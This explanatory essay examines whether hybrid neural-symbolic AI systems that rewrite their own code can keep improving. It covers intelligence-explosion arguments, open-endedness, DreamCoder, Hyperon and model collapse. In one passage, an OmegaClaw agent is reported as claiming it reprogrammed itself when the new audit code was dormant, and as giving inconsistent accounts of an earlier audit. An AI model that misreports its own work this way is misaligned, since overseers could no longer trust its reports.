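# Can hybrid neural and symbolic AI systems that correct their own code keep improving themselves?

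## What the claim says and the ideas needed to judge it

A hybrid AI system, also called neuro-symbolic, joins a neural network that learned its behaviour from data to symbolic structure: explicit programs, rules, equations or proofs that people and machines can read, run and check step by step. Because neural networks can now write working code, and much of a hybrid system is code, engineers can have the system look for faults in its own programs and rewrite them. Some proponents hold that such a system could keep improving itself with no fixed end point. Long before this technology existed, the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected that machines would one day design all later machines. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about how far such a process could go.

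### One loop and its parts

A system that repairs software bugs can also try to improve its own code. It attempts a batch of bug reports, and automatic tests check each repair and find that many fail. A language model reads the records of the failures and finds, for example, that the system's editing tool overwrites a whole file when only three lines need to change. The model writes a better editing tool into the code that runs it, and the new version of the system attempts the bug reports again. If the new version repairs more bugs, it can become the starting point for another round. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran roughly this kind of loop in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

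The language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network computes scores for the possible next tokens, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The scores depend on the weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. In the loop above, the weights never change, so researchers call the model frozen.

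All the changes were to the scaffold, often called the harness, which is the ordinary program code around the model: its instructions, tools, memory, workflow and stopping rules. The scaffold is the symbolic half of this hybrid, and anyone can read its code, including the new editing tool, in a way they can't read the model's weights.

An evaluator determines whether one version is better than another. In the example, the tests are the evaluator, but proof checkers, measurements, human raters and other language models can also fill this role. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as a system taking part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". In the example, "better" means passing more of these tests on these bug reports, so a version could count as better even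 if it were worse at everything else.

Whether the system improved depends on where its boundary is drawn. The new editing tool improves the system if the boundary includes the whole workflow, but not if it includes only the model, whose weights haven't changed. For this reason, Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, keeps the boundary fixed throughout any comparison. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raises the same difficulty as a critic, asking what exactly the "self" in self-improvement is.

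### Four claims under one name

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write a single round of improvement as

$$X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k;\ \Phi_k)$$

Here $X_k$ is the thing being revised in round $k$, $\Phi_k$ is the feedback available in that round, and $I_k$ is the improvement procedure, which proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. People use "self-improvement" for at least four different claims about this formula, and often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

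Correcting an answer is the most modest case. $X$ is a single output, and the system that produced it doesn't change. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a language model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and revises it. The revision doesn't always fix what was wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation, covering nine language models and seven language pairs, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. Models also have a poor record of correcting their answers without outside evidence.

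A system improves at a task when $X$ is the system and the change lasts. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, became much stronger by playing against itself during training, and the improvement lasted. But its human designers created the training method, $I$, and getting better at Go did not make AlphaGo better at designing training methods.

A system gets better at improving itself only if $I$ changes and the new procedure produces larger gains than the old one would have. Sunehag calls a measurable form of this "recursive gain". A system shows it when the successor it helps to build needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources and information. Measuring the work matters because a laboratory that doubles its computers may progress faster with a procedure that is no better than before.

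Liu and colleagues report the right kind of experiment on MetaRSI-v1, a system for automated AI research. Two copies started from the same state with matched budgets, one with an updated improvement procedure and one without. In the next term of work, the updated copy gained 7.2 points and the other gained 4.9. Over five terms, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. This is evidence, in one setting, that the system got better at improving itself. However, the resources used to update the procedure were counted separately, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether the update was worth them. Both copies also gained less per term as the experiment went on. A similar comparison on AIDE², another research system, was inconclusive, with scores of about 0.780 and 0.782 after three runs on each side.

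A system improves without a ceiling if its gains continue across the whole sequence $X_1, X_2, X_3, \dots$, reach new kinds of ability, and do not level off at a limit that the design set in advance. Human science and technology are the usual example. Results in one field become tools in another, and people using those tools find problems that nobody could have stated earlier. The evidence for AI is thinner. Chen and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that open-ended self-improvement remained bounded in every respect that current evidence could measure. The limits were the need for outside checks, the tendency of closed loops to degrade, and computing power.

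With coding systems, it is particularly easy to confuse getting better at a task with getting better at self-improvement. Rewriting one's own scaffold is a coding task, so a better coder should be better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues state this as a key assumption, and it is reasonable, but it can fail. Liu and colleagues cite work on a system called HGM in which an agent's current score diverged from the productivity of its descendants. Fixing other people's bugs and knowing which change to one's own tools will help three versions later are related skills, but they may not improve together.

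The phrase "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion because some people define it more strictly than others. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Good and the definition to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who decades later used the phrase for self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on tasks. Sunehag also requires the gains to continue along a sequence of systems, each of which helps to produce the next. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses a stricter definition still in its 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, where the phrase means an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The essay says "We are not there yet". A scaffold that rewrites its own improvement procedure around a frozen model could meet Yudkowsky's definition but fall far short of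 Anthropic's.

### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets the argument as describing a feedback process in technological development that could involve people, AI systems and laboratories together. The argument does not require a program that edits its own source code.

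Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into steps so that readers could see where it might fail. In his version, AI₁ is the first machine more intelligent than any human, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each machine AIₙ then creates a machine AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ. After enough generations, the series reaches a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

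The argument depends mostly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This states improving at improving as a general law. Without it, the series stops. If AI₂ surpasses AI₁ at medicine, law and physics but is no better at designing machines, it is an advance, but it can build nothing that AI₁ could not have built. Good's wording makes this gap hard to see, because a machine that surpasses humans at everything surpasses them at design by definition. But that covers only the first step, and every later step requires a further gain in design ability.

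Chalmers names several ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or may correlate poorly with skill at design. Returns may also diminish: a 10% increase in one generation might yield 5% in the next, then 2.5%. Every generation would still improve on its parent, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%. If the increase stayed at 10%, the level would double within eight generations.

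Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't depend on the concept of intelligence. It works for any self-amplifying capacity, meaning one whose increases bring proportionate or greater increases in the ability to create systems with that capacity. His example is programming ability, which makes a 1965 argument about ultraintelligent machines relevant to a bug-fixing loop. If better programmers build still better programmers, programming ability will grow, along with any other abilities that correlate with it.

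How fast it grows depends on how hard each further gain is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put this in a formula, which Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examines as a critic:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

$I$ is the system's intelligence, optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving it, and recalcitrance is the effort needed per unit of gain. Suppose the system does its own design work, so that the effort is proportional to $I$. With constant recalcitrance, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as $1/I$, the growth rate is proportional to $I^2$, and the formula has $I$ reaching infinity in finite time (hyperbolic growth). If recalcitrance instead rises as $I^2$, $I$ grows like the square root of time, which keeps slowing but has no upper limit. Diminishing returns therefore do not always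 impose a ceiling, because the outcome depends on how steeply they diminish.

Thorstad thinks the returns diminish steeply enough to rule out an intelligence explosion. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry kept adding labour and capital, while the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Chalmers supports proportionality by pointing to the large difference between what Alan Turing could design and what an average person could. Thorstad objects that one favourable case from the earliest days of computing is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement.

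However, Chalmers only needs proportionality to hold for one type of system and for enough steps, perhaps a hundred. Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may do little harm to research that goes a short way beyond current knowledge. They disagree about how many rounds of improvement come before returns fall away, and neither can settle that from first principles. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take a middle view in *From AGI to ASI*. They argue that AI that speeds up AI research could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, but that friction in finite systems typically bends such curves into an S-shape. No one knows where the bend will come for automated AI research, because the automation has only just begun.

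### What "open-ended" means

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the most exact definition of improvement without a set end. A system is open-ended for a given observer if and only if the successive artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable to that observer. An artifact can be a design, a proof, a game strategy or a new version of the system itself.

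The observer studies the first $t$ artifacts and then tries to predict artifact $T$, which comes later. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error of that prediction and $\mathbb{E}$ for its average over chance. The sequence is novel when

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, an observer who stops studying will always meet something later that is harder to predict than what came before. The sequence is learnable when

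$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that studying more of the history always makes a later artifact easier to predict. Applied to the bug-fixing loop, an engineer who has read the first fifty versions should find some much later version more surprising than version 100, and should find it less surprising after reading another hundred.

Novelty and learnability each exclude cases that the other would allow. A television showing random static is learnable, but it stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels, it stays novel, but the observer learns nothing from the history. Open-endedness also depends on the observer. Aircraft designs that are open-ended for an engineering student may be impossible for a mouse to learn from and contain nothing new for a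 superintelligent alien.

These conditions do not require new artifacts to be better than earlier ones, so meeting them is not enough to show self-improvement. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that the players could learn from, but all of these strategies were for Go. Judging self-improvement also requires asking whether the new artifacts score higher on something worth improving, and whether they extend to new kinds of ability.

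Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the period considered. Hughes and colleagues separate systems that stay open-ended over any period from those that do so only up to some horizon. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, is open-ended only up to a horizon. Novelty began to level off after about a month of training because of limits in the richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. POET, which evolves obstacle courses alongside the agents that must cross them, will level off once its agents can solve every terrain that its encoding can express. Both systems used search methods designed for open-endedness, but their environments limited how long they could keep producing novelty.

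When a system rewrites its own code, an open-ended search method typically keeps many earlier versions and lets new ones branch from any of them, including versions that looked unpromising. This helps the system escape dead ends, but it cannot supply improvements that the frozen model is unable to write or the tests are unable to detect. In the work of Zhang and colleagues, the system also could not edit the search method. No finite experiment can show that improvement will never stop, only that it had not stopped by the end of the experiment.

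A fixed evaluator lets researchers compare version 5 of a system with version 500, but it also sets a maximum score. If the system may also rewrite the evaluator, the maximum disappears, and so does the common measure for comparing versions. Chen and colleagues' main distinction is between bounded refinement, which is judged by a fixed outside evaluator, and open-ended improvement, which also changes the criteria. Nearly all the work they surveyed is bounded.

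### The questions to ask, in order

Someone judging a particular system can analyze the claim made about it by asking six questions. Their order matters because the answer to each affects what the later ones mean.

1. What can change? The answer may be a single output, the scaffold, the weights, the improvement procedure or the evaluator. Whatever the system cannot change is a candidate for its ceiling.
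2. What decides that a change is better? A proof checker, a test suite and another language model's opinion differ greatly in how easily a bad change can get past them.
3. What did the experiment measure? Higher scores on a task are evidence of improving at that task. Evidence of improving at improving takes a comparison between the old procedure and the new one, from the same starting point and with equal resources. Salvaggio adds that gains on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as code, need not carry over to the other abilities that self-improvement would require.
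4. Do the gains continue? One needs the size of the gain in each round, and what each round cost.
5. Do they reach the model? A better scaffold around frozen weights may or may not help anyone to train better weights.
6. Is the system safe as it changes? According to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), this turns on whether a change stays within one episode or carries over into later behaviour and later updates, where selection and inheritance can sustain a fault or amplify it.

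## Hybrid designs and what each one can change

To find out what a hybrid system can change, we can list its parts and note whether each was learned or written by a programmer, and whether the system can alter it. The origin of a part doesn't determine whether the system can alter it. In most self-rewriting systems, the language model's weights stay fixed even though they were learned from data. A programmer may have written the first version of a search tool by hand, and the system may replace it within an hour.

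### Seed AI

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gave the name "seed AI" to an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. Yudkowsky pictured a mind as many specialised, interdependent subsystems organised on five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. This is more than a neural network paired with a reasoning program. People would build a clumsy first version, and the system would take over some of the building as it came to understand its own parts. In principle, it could revise any of its own code.

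A system that is allowed to edit all of its own code may not be able to edit it well. Yudkowsky expected an early seed AI to improve only small components, and only where the programmers supplied a simple measure of performance. He described four stages of self-improvement. In the first, the system applies a fixed set of routines, as an optimising compiler does, and stops when it has used them up. In the second, it searches for improvements, but each further step needs exponentially more computing. In the third, it always has more possible improvements available than it can carry out, but only the programmers' changes open up new areas of design. In the fourth, the system's own changes also open up new areas.

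Yudkowsky also separated the improver from the content it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays roughly constant while the content builds on itself. His example is human culture, where knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire but the brain hardly changes. In a strongly self-improving process, better content makes the improver itself more intelligent. A frozen language model that keeps adding to its tools looks a lot like the cultural case. The match is imperfect because the tools also help to write the next tools, but the model itself stays as constant as the brain.

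The chapter is theoretical and reports no working system. Yudkowsky warned that recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI", because it would help only once the system already had some intelligence to apply. Parts of the chapter are out of date. In 2002 he thought no AI could work out for itself what two implementations of the same data structure have in common, which language models now do routinely. Yudkowsky (2006) said in a mailing list reply that many of his opinions had changed since he wrote the chapter.

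### OpenCog Hyperon

The seed AI chapter appeared in a 2007 book co-edited by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build a system with similar aims. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) describe the current version, a redesign of the older OpenCog system. They intend it to reach and then surpass human-level general intelligence through a mixture of autonomous learning and human teaching.

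Hyperon keeps its knowledge in the Atomspace, a metagraph (a network in which links can connect other links as well as individual items). Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa, reads and rewrites this network, and developers can store MeTTa programs inside it. According to *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021), the purpose is to let the knowledge network transform itself in useful ways.

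Suppose the Atomspace contains a rule that an agent should search its memory before the web. Another program can find that rule, count how often it led to a good answer, and replace it. The system edits its rules with the same operations it uses on its facts, and few designs make self-modification this easy. But ease of editing is no reason to think the new rule is better, and software outside the Atomspace still has to execute its contents.

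The most visible product so far is OmegaClaw, a conversational agent with long-term memory. Its control loop is about 200 lines of MeTTa, which developers can inspect and modify, according to the developer guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*. Goertzel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models, and systems centred on them, would not reach human-level general intelligence. OmegaClaw nevertheless relies on ordinary language models for its dialogue, with a layer of Hyperon memory and reasoning that Goertzel calls "thin but real" in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* (2026).

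Goertzel's main example of self-modification is a conversation about honesty. He gave an OmegaClaw agent a mathematical paper on when honesty benefits an AI. The agent objected that the paper assumed an AI could detect its own inconsistencies, and cited an earlier audit in which a colleague had to point out its inflated beliefs about itself. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about scheduled audits. A few days later, the agent reported that it had written code to run such audits.

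Goertzel's subtitle says that the agent "reprogrammed itself accordingly", but the agent wrote that the scheduled audit system was "validated but dormant" and that the new pieces were not running in its continuous loop. The agent's accounts of the earlier audit also differ. In one, outside challenge exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven, and in another the colleague caught two. The episode shows that the agent can criticise a proposal and draft code in response, but Goertzel reports no measurement of whether it became more honest or better at anything else.

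In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel (2026) later proposed a more systematic plan in which groups of OmegaClaw agents add one new mechanism at a time, compare the new version with its parent under matched conditions, and then keep the mechanism, set it aside or reject it. The team did not yet have the tests this plan requires, so it drew up ten test environments, including a maze, a code repository and a setting for mathematical proofs. Goertzel expects better agents to build the next mechanism more effectively, but he calls this a hypothesis that "remains to be demonstrated".

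### DreamCoder

DreamCoder has a narrower aim and much better evidence. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) built it to solve problems by writing short programs, and it gets better at writing them by extending its own programming language. In a typical task, the system receives a few example inputs and outputs, such as scrambled lists and the same lists in order, and must write a program that turns each input into its output. The system repeats a cycle of three phases.

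In the first phase, which Ellis and colleagues call waking, the system searches for a program $\rho$ that solves each task $x$, using a library of functions $L$:

$$\rho_x = \arg\max_{\rho}\ P[x \mid \rho]\,P[\rho \mid L]$$

For tasks with input and output examples, $P[x \mid \rho]$ is 1 if the program reproduces the examples and 0 otherwise. $P[\rho \mid L]$ is higher for programs that are short when written with the functions in the library. The system therefore searches for the simplest program that works. A neural network ranks the candidates so that the system tries the most promising ones first.

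The second phase is abstraction. DreamCoder rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms, looks for recurring fragments, and turns the useful ones into new library functions. It chooses the library that minimizes the total length of the library and the rewritten solutions. If a ten-symbol fragment occurs in five solutions, writing it out each time takes 50 symbols. Storing it once and calling it by a one-symbol name takes about 15, so DreamCoder adds it to the library. The system extracted the general operation of applying any function to every item in a list from two programs, one that doubles every number and one that subtracts one from every number.

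During the third phase, dreaming, the system trains the neural network. Half of the training examples are real tasks it has solved. For the other half, the system assembles random programs from its library, runs them to create new problems, and solves those. Researchers typically supply only 100 to 200 real tasks, too few to train a large network, but the system can use its library to generate as many more as training requires.

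The library makes the search easier by shortening programs, and the network does so by narrowing the choice of functions at each step. The number of programs to consider is roughly breadth raised to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of plausible functions at each step and depth is the length of the program. With 20 functions, there are about $4 \times 10^{41}$ sequences of 32 steps. If the library grows to 40 functions but the same job now takes five steps, there are about 100 million. If the network can then narrow the choice to five functions at each step, there are 3,125.

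These figures are only illustrative, but DreamCoder's solution to list sorting shrank in this way. The system first learned to filter a list, then to find the largest element, then the $n$th largest, with each step using the one before. It finally sorted lists by taking the largest element, then the second largest, and so on. The finished program has five function calls and took less than ten minutes to find. Written with only the original functions, it has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than $10^{72}$ years.

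DreamCoder solved 3.7% of the 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition before learning and 79.6% afterwards. It had ten minutes for each problem and had not trained on any of them. With the competition's larger computing budget, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the best competitor. In another experiment, DreamCoder started with basic list operations and arithmetic and tried to recover 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data. It first built up operations on vectors, and after eight cycles it had learned 93% of the laws and identities.

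This is lasting improvement at a task, and the new functions also make later ones easier to find. DreamCoder can build a language for drawing or for physics, but the researchers supply the tasks, and the system cannot edit the three-phase cycle or the rule that shorter is better. In most domains, scores stopped rising after about a day of training. Later researchers kept the library and strengthened the search. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) added a language model to propose programs, which brings DreamCoder's idea close to the fourth family.

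### Language models with editable scaffolds

Most recent self-rewriting systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, put a language model inside a scaffold that the system can edit. The model learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, so it doesn't need to rediscover filtering or sorting. Engineers write the first scaffold and usually choose the tests.

DreamCoder retrains its network, which starts with very little knowledge, in every cycle. Systems built on a frozen language model can try a large range of changes because the model starts with broad knowledge, but the loop doesn't update the model's weights. These systems have to store their discoveries in the scaffold as code or text, where the model can access them next time.

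The code around a model, or its harness, can greatly affect the model's performance. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents must explore unfamiliar environments and work out their goals. Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests. This shows how much a system could gain by finding the right change to its harness, though people wrote both harnesses here, so it is not an example of self-improvement.

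| Design | What it learns | What people program | What it may edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed AI (theory only) | Concepts and skills | The first subsystems and early performance measures | In principle, all its code | In principle, nothing |
| Hyperon, as used in OmegaClaw | Memories and rules, while the language model arrives already trained | MeTTa, the first control loop and the reasoning methods | Programs and knowledge in the Atomspace | The language model's weights and the software that executes MeTTa |
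| DreamCoder | A library of functions and a network that guides search | The starting functions, the tasks and the learning cycle | The library and the network's weights | The tasks, the learning cycle and the preference for short programs |
| Language model with an editable scaffold | The model's weights, before the loop begins | The first scaffold and usually the tests | Instructions, tools, memory and workflow | The weights, usually the tests and often the search method |

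### Does symbolic structure help?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made the best-known case for hybrids. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he discussed a small neural network trained to copy binary numbers. All the training examples were even, so the last digit was always 0. When the network received an odd number, it tended to get the last digit wrong. A person who saw the same examples would probably infer the rule that the output is the same as the input and apply it to any number.

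The network failed because it learned each output digit separately, and nothing in its training required the last one to be 1. The rule $f(x) = x$ contains a variable, so it applies to untried values too. Marcus argued that a mind needs operations over variables. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he called for systems that combine learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning. Ellis and colleagues give a similar reason for using programs. They say programs tend to extrapolate beyond their examples, while purely statistical methods mostly interpolate between them.

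This matters for self-improvement because a tool written in round 3 has to work on the problems that come up in round 30. A correct sorting program will sort lists far longer than any in its tests. But explicit rules don't guarantee generalization. A program that contains the wrong rule will apply it just as consistently, and a short program can fit every example by accident.

Marcus's old example is also a poor guide to current models, which can copy odd numbers and write a program for $f(x) = x$. Large networks may have learned to handle variables well enough without any special structure. But a model that writes and runs a program to get an exact answer is using the kind of structure Marcus recommended. Its success supports his view that explicit rules are useful and weakens the view that people must design a reasoning component by hand.

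Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, drew the opposite lesson from the history of AI in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and general methods that could use more computation overtook these systems. Sutton cites chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game.

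This is a serious warning for a system that is supposed to improve without a fixed end point. A hand-built structure that helps in the first ten rounds may hold the system back in the next hundred, especially if the system can't edit it. The history doesn't fit the lesson perfectly, since the 1997 chess program also had an evaluation function that experts had tuned by hand. Still, Sutton's examples cover several decades and very different problems, and the growth of language models since 2019 is another example.

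Sutton objects to building human knowledge into AI systems. He names search and learning as the two methods that keep benefiting from more computation, and either can produce symbolic structure. DreamCoder finds its programs by search and learns its library, so Marcus and Sutton could each credit much of its success to his own approach. They would disagree more about Hyperon, whose designers have planned a collection of mechanisms for logic, attention, motivation and memory. Goertzel defends this design by rejecting the idea that one learning rule or one giant network will do everything. He has not yet shown that the collection outperforms a language model given the same computing power.

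Some critics think hybrid AI has a long record of failure because engineers who couldn't build an ability into a model tried to fake it by attaching a separate component. They see a scaffold that tells a language model to plan, criticise itself and keep notes as another such attempt, and think training the model to do these things directly would work better. Defenders reply that even a clumsy scaffold could help researchers find better training methods, which would then make the scaffold unnecessary.

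The Astra scores partly support both sides. Changing the surrounding code shifted even a very strong model's score by 37 percentage points, so scaffolds still matter. But the better adapter let the model keep its own reasoning and added no planner or logic engine, which is closer to removing an obstacle than to supplying a missing ability.

### What counts as a hybrid

The dispute is hard to settle partly because people disagree about what a hybrid is. If any language model that runs code qualifies, nearly every coding agent is a hybrid, and we learn almost nothing about why hybrids can improve themselves from the claim that they can. If a hybrid must have a separate module for symbolic reasoning, most leading language-model systems don't qualify, although there is a good case that AlphaProof does, since it searches for proofs that an independent program checks. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim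 (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, define symbolic work by its function, without requiring a separate module, and count frontier models that do this work as neurosymbolic.

Removing the symbolic part and measuring what is lost is more informative. Both versions should have the same neural model, problems and computing budget, because the version without the symbolic part could otherwise do worse simply because it used less computation. Goertzel's plan for testing new mechanisms suggests a fuller comparison that measures the system with neither component, with each one alone, and with both. This can show whether the components together achieve something that their separate contributions would not predict.

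Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, provide part of such a comparison. Their program AlexNot contains no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Combined with a purely neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, and Case and Danger conclude that the combination beats either part alone. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, so their difference does not measure the neural system's share. Measuring what the symbolic part adds requires comparing the combination with the neural system alone on the same leaderboard puzzles.

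A large loss also needs careful interpretation. Yudkowsky points out that removing a person's heart stops the whole system rather than making the person less efficient. Similarly, a coding agent that can't run code may score zero, which shows that it needs this ability but not that the ability deserves all the credit. It is also fairer to rebuild the system without the part than to remove the part from a system that had come to rely on it. For a self-rewriting agent, one could let the model solve the same problems with the original scaffold and as many attempts. If it does just as well, the rewritten code contributed little.

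Ellis and colleagues trained versions of DreamCoder that each lacked one component. In drawing pictures and building block towers, the full system learned to solve nearly all the held-out tasks. Versions without the library-building phase or without the neural network solved at most 60%, as did the other methods they tried. DreamCoder therefore needs both its neural and symbolic parts to do well on these tasks. The researchers also tracked how the library grew, which bears more directly on self-improvement than the final score does. The neural network helped the system build deeper libraries, in which new functions called functions it had learned earlier, and deeper libraries went with more solved tasks (a correlation of 0.79).

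## Why self-correction needs evidence from outside the model

DreamCoder can check every program it writes against correct outputs that researchers supply. Most of a self-rewriting system's work has no correct outputs to check against. When the system must choose between two plans, two explanations or two versions of a tool, the easiest evaluator to use is the language model itself. If the model's own judgement were good enough, the system could keep improving without people and without fixed tests that cap its score. So the second thing to check about any self-improving system is whether it evaluates its changes using anything besides the model's own judgement.

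In January, Zenil (2026) claimed to prove in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* that language models of any architecture inevitably degrade as they learn more and more from their own output. The revised paper, which he wrote with Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, withdraws part of this claim, but the paper's core argument holds.

### Why imitation gives no direction

A language model $Q$ gives every possible text a probability. Suppose developers train a successor $R$ on text that $Q$ wrote. The standard training method penalises $R$ whenever it gives a low probability to the text in front of it. Averaged over everything $Q$ might write, the penalty (the loss) is

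$$-\sum_x Q(x)\log R(x) = H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

$H(Q)$ is the entropy of $Q$, which measures how varied its output is and does not depend on $R$. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $R$'s probabilities are from $Q$'s. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match exactly, so the successor with the lowest loss is a copy of $Q$.

For example, suppose $Q$ answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. A copy of $Q$ has a loss of 0.88 bits on this question. A successor that is right 80% of the time would be a better model, but its loss is 0.92 bits, so training pushes it back towards 70%. A successor that is right 60% of the time has a loss of 0.91 bits. The loss rises whether the successor gets better or worse, because it measures how far the successor departs from $Q$.

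### How a closed loop loses variety

In practice the successor learns from a finite sample, so it isn't a perfect copy. Zenil and colleagues measure the diversity $V$ of a model's output as the chance that two items drawn at random differ. If the successor reproduces the frequencies in a sample of $N$ items, then on average

$$V_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)V_t$$

A model that gives two answers equally often has a diversity of $V = 0.50$. If each generation learns from 100 samples of the previous one's output, each round keeps 99% of the diversity on average. After 100 rounds, about 37% remains, and $V$ has fallen to about 0.18, the diversity of a 90-to-10 split.

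Rare items disappear first. A type of item that occurs once in a thousand has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and a successor that only copies that sample cannot bring it back. Researchers call this progressive loss model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, whose experiments Zenil cites, observed it in language models and image generators, which lost the rare parts of the original data before the common ones.

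The same formula shows that collapse can be very slow. With a million items in each round instead of 100, a hundred rounds would reduce diversity by about 0.01%. The formula also assumes that each generation's output replaces all earlier data, so the result doesn't apply when developers keep the original data and add to it.

A closed loop can also drift. In the January paper, each round adds a small random error to the average of the model's output. Without real-world data, these errors accumulate as a random walk, and after 100 rounds the typical drift is ten times a single round's error. If a tenth of each round's data comes from the real world, the drift levels off at about 2.3 times a single round's error.

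### How much outside evidence is enough

Let $P$ be the true distribution, the one we would like the model to match, and let $\alpha_t$ be the share of round $t$'s training data that comes from it. If the successor fits the mixture perfectly, then

$$Q_{t+1} - P = (1-\alpha_t)(Q_t - P)$$

Each round multiplies the remaining error by $1-\alpha_t$. If the outside share is $1/(t+2)$, it starts at a half, then falls to a third, a quarter and so on. The fraction of the initial error that remains is $\frac12 \times \frac23 \times \frac34 \times \cdots$, which is a tenth after nine rounds and a hundredth after 99. The error goes to zero even though the outside share does too. If the share is instead $1/(t+2)^2$, it starts at a quarter, then falls to a ninth. After nine rounds 55% of the initial error remains, and it never falls below half, however long the process runs.

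The difference is that the shares in the first schedule add up without limit, while those in the second never total more than about 0.65. A system can therefore rely less and less on outside evidence and still converge on the truth, as long as the outside share doesn't shrink too quickly. This contradicts the January paper's claim that collapse follows whenever the outside share approaches zero. The revised paper drops that claim.

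The revised version also drops a claim about the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. In January, Zenil argued that searching over programs escapes this limit. The revised version says that the limit applies to every method, and that a program search can only make better use of information already there.

These calculations assume a fixed truth and a perfect fit. Training a large model involves neither, so I would not use them to predict how much outside data a real system needs.

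### What counts as outside evidence

Outside evidence can come from sources other than people. Zenil and colleagues accept self-play in a game with fixed rules, a proof checker such as the one AlphaProof uses, and code run against trusted tests. In each case, the system may produce all the data itself, but it doesn't control how that data is judged. They also point out that a very autonomous system could seek out more evidence than a supervised one by designing its own experiments.

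This brings Zenil and colleagues close to many of the people they seem to oppose. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as an automated loop that runs without continuous human supervision, and explicitly allows separate verifiers and teacher models. A system can fit that definition and still get all the outside evidence that Zenil and colleagues ask for.

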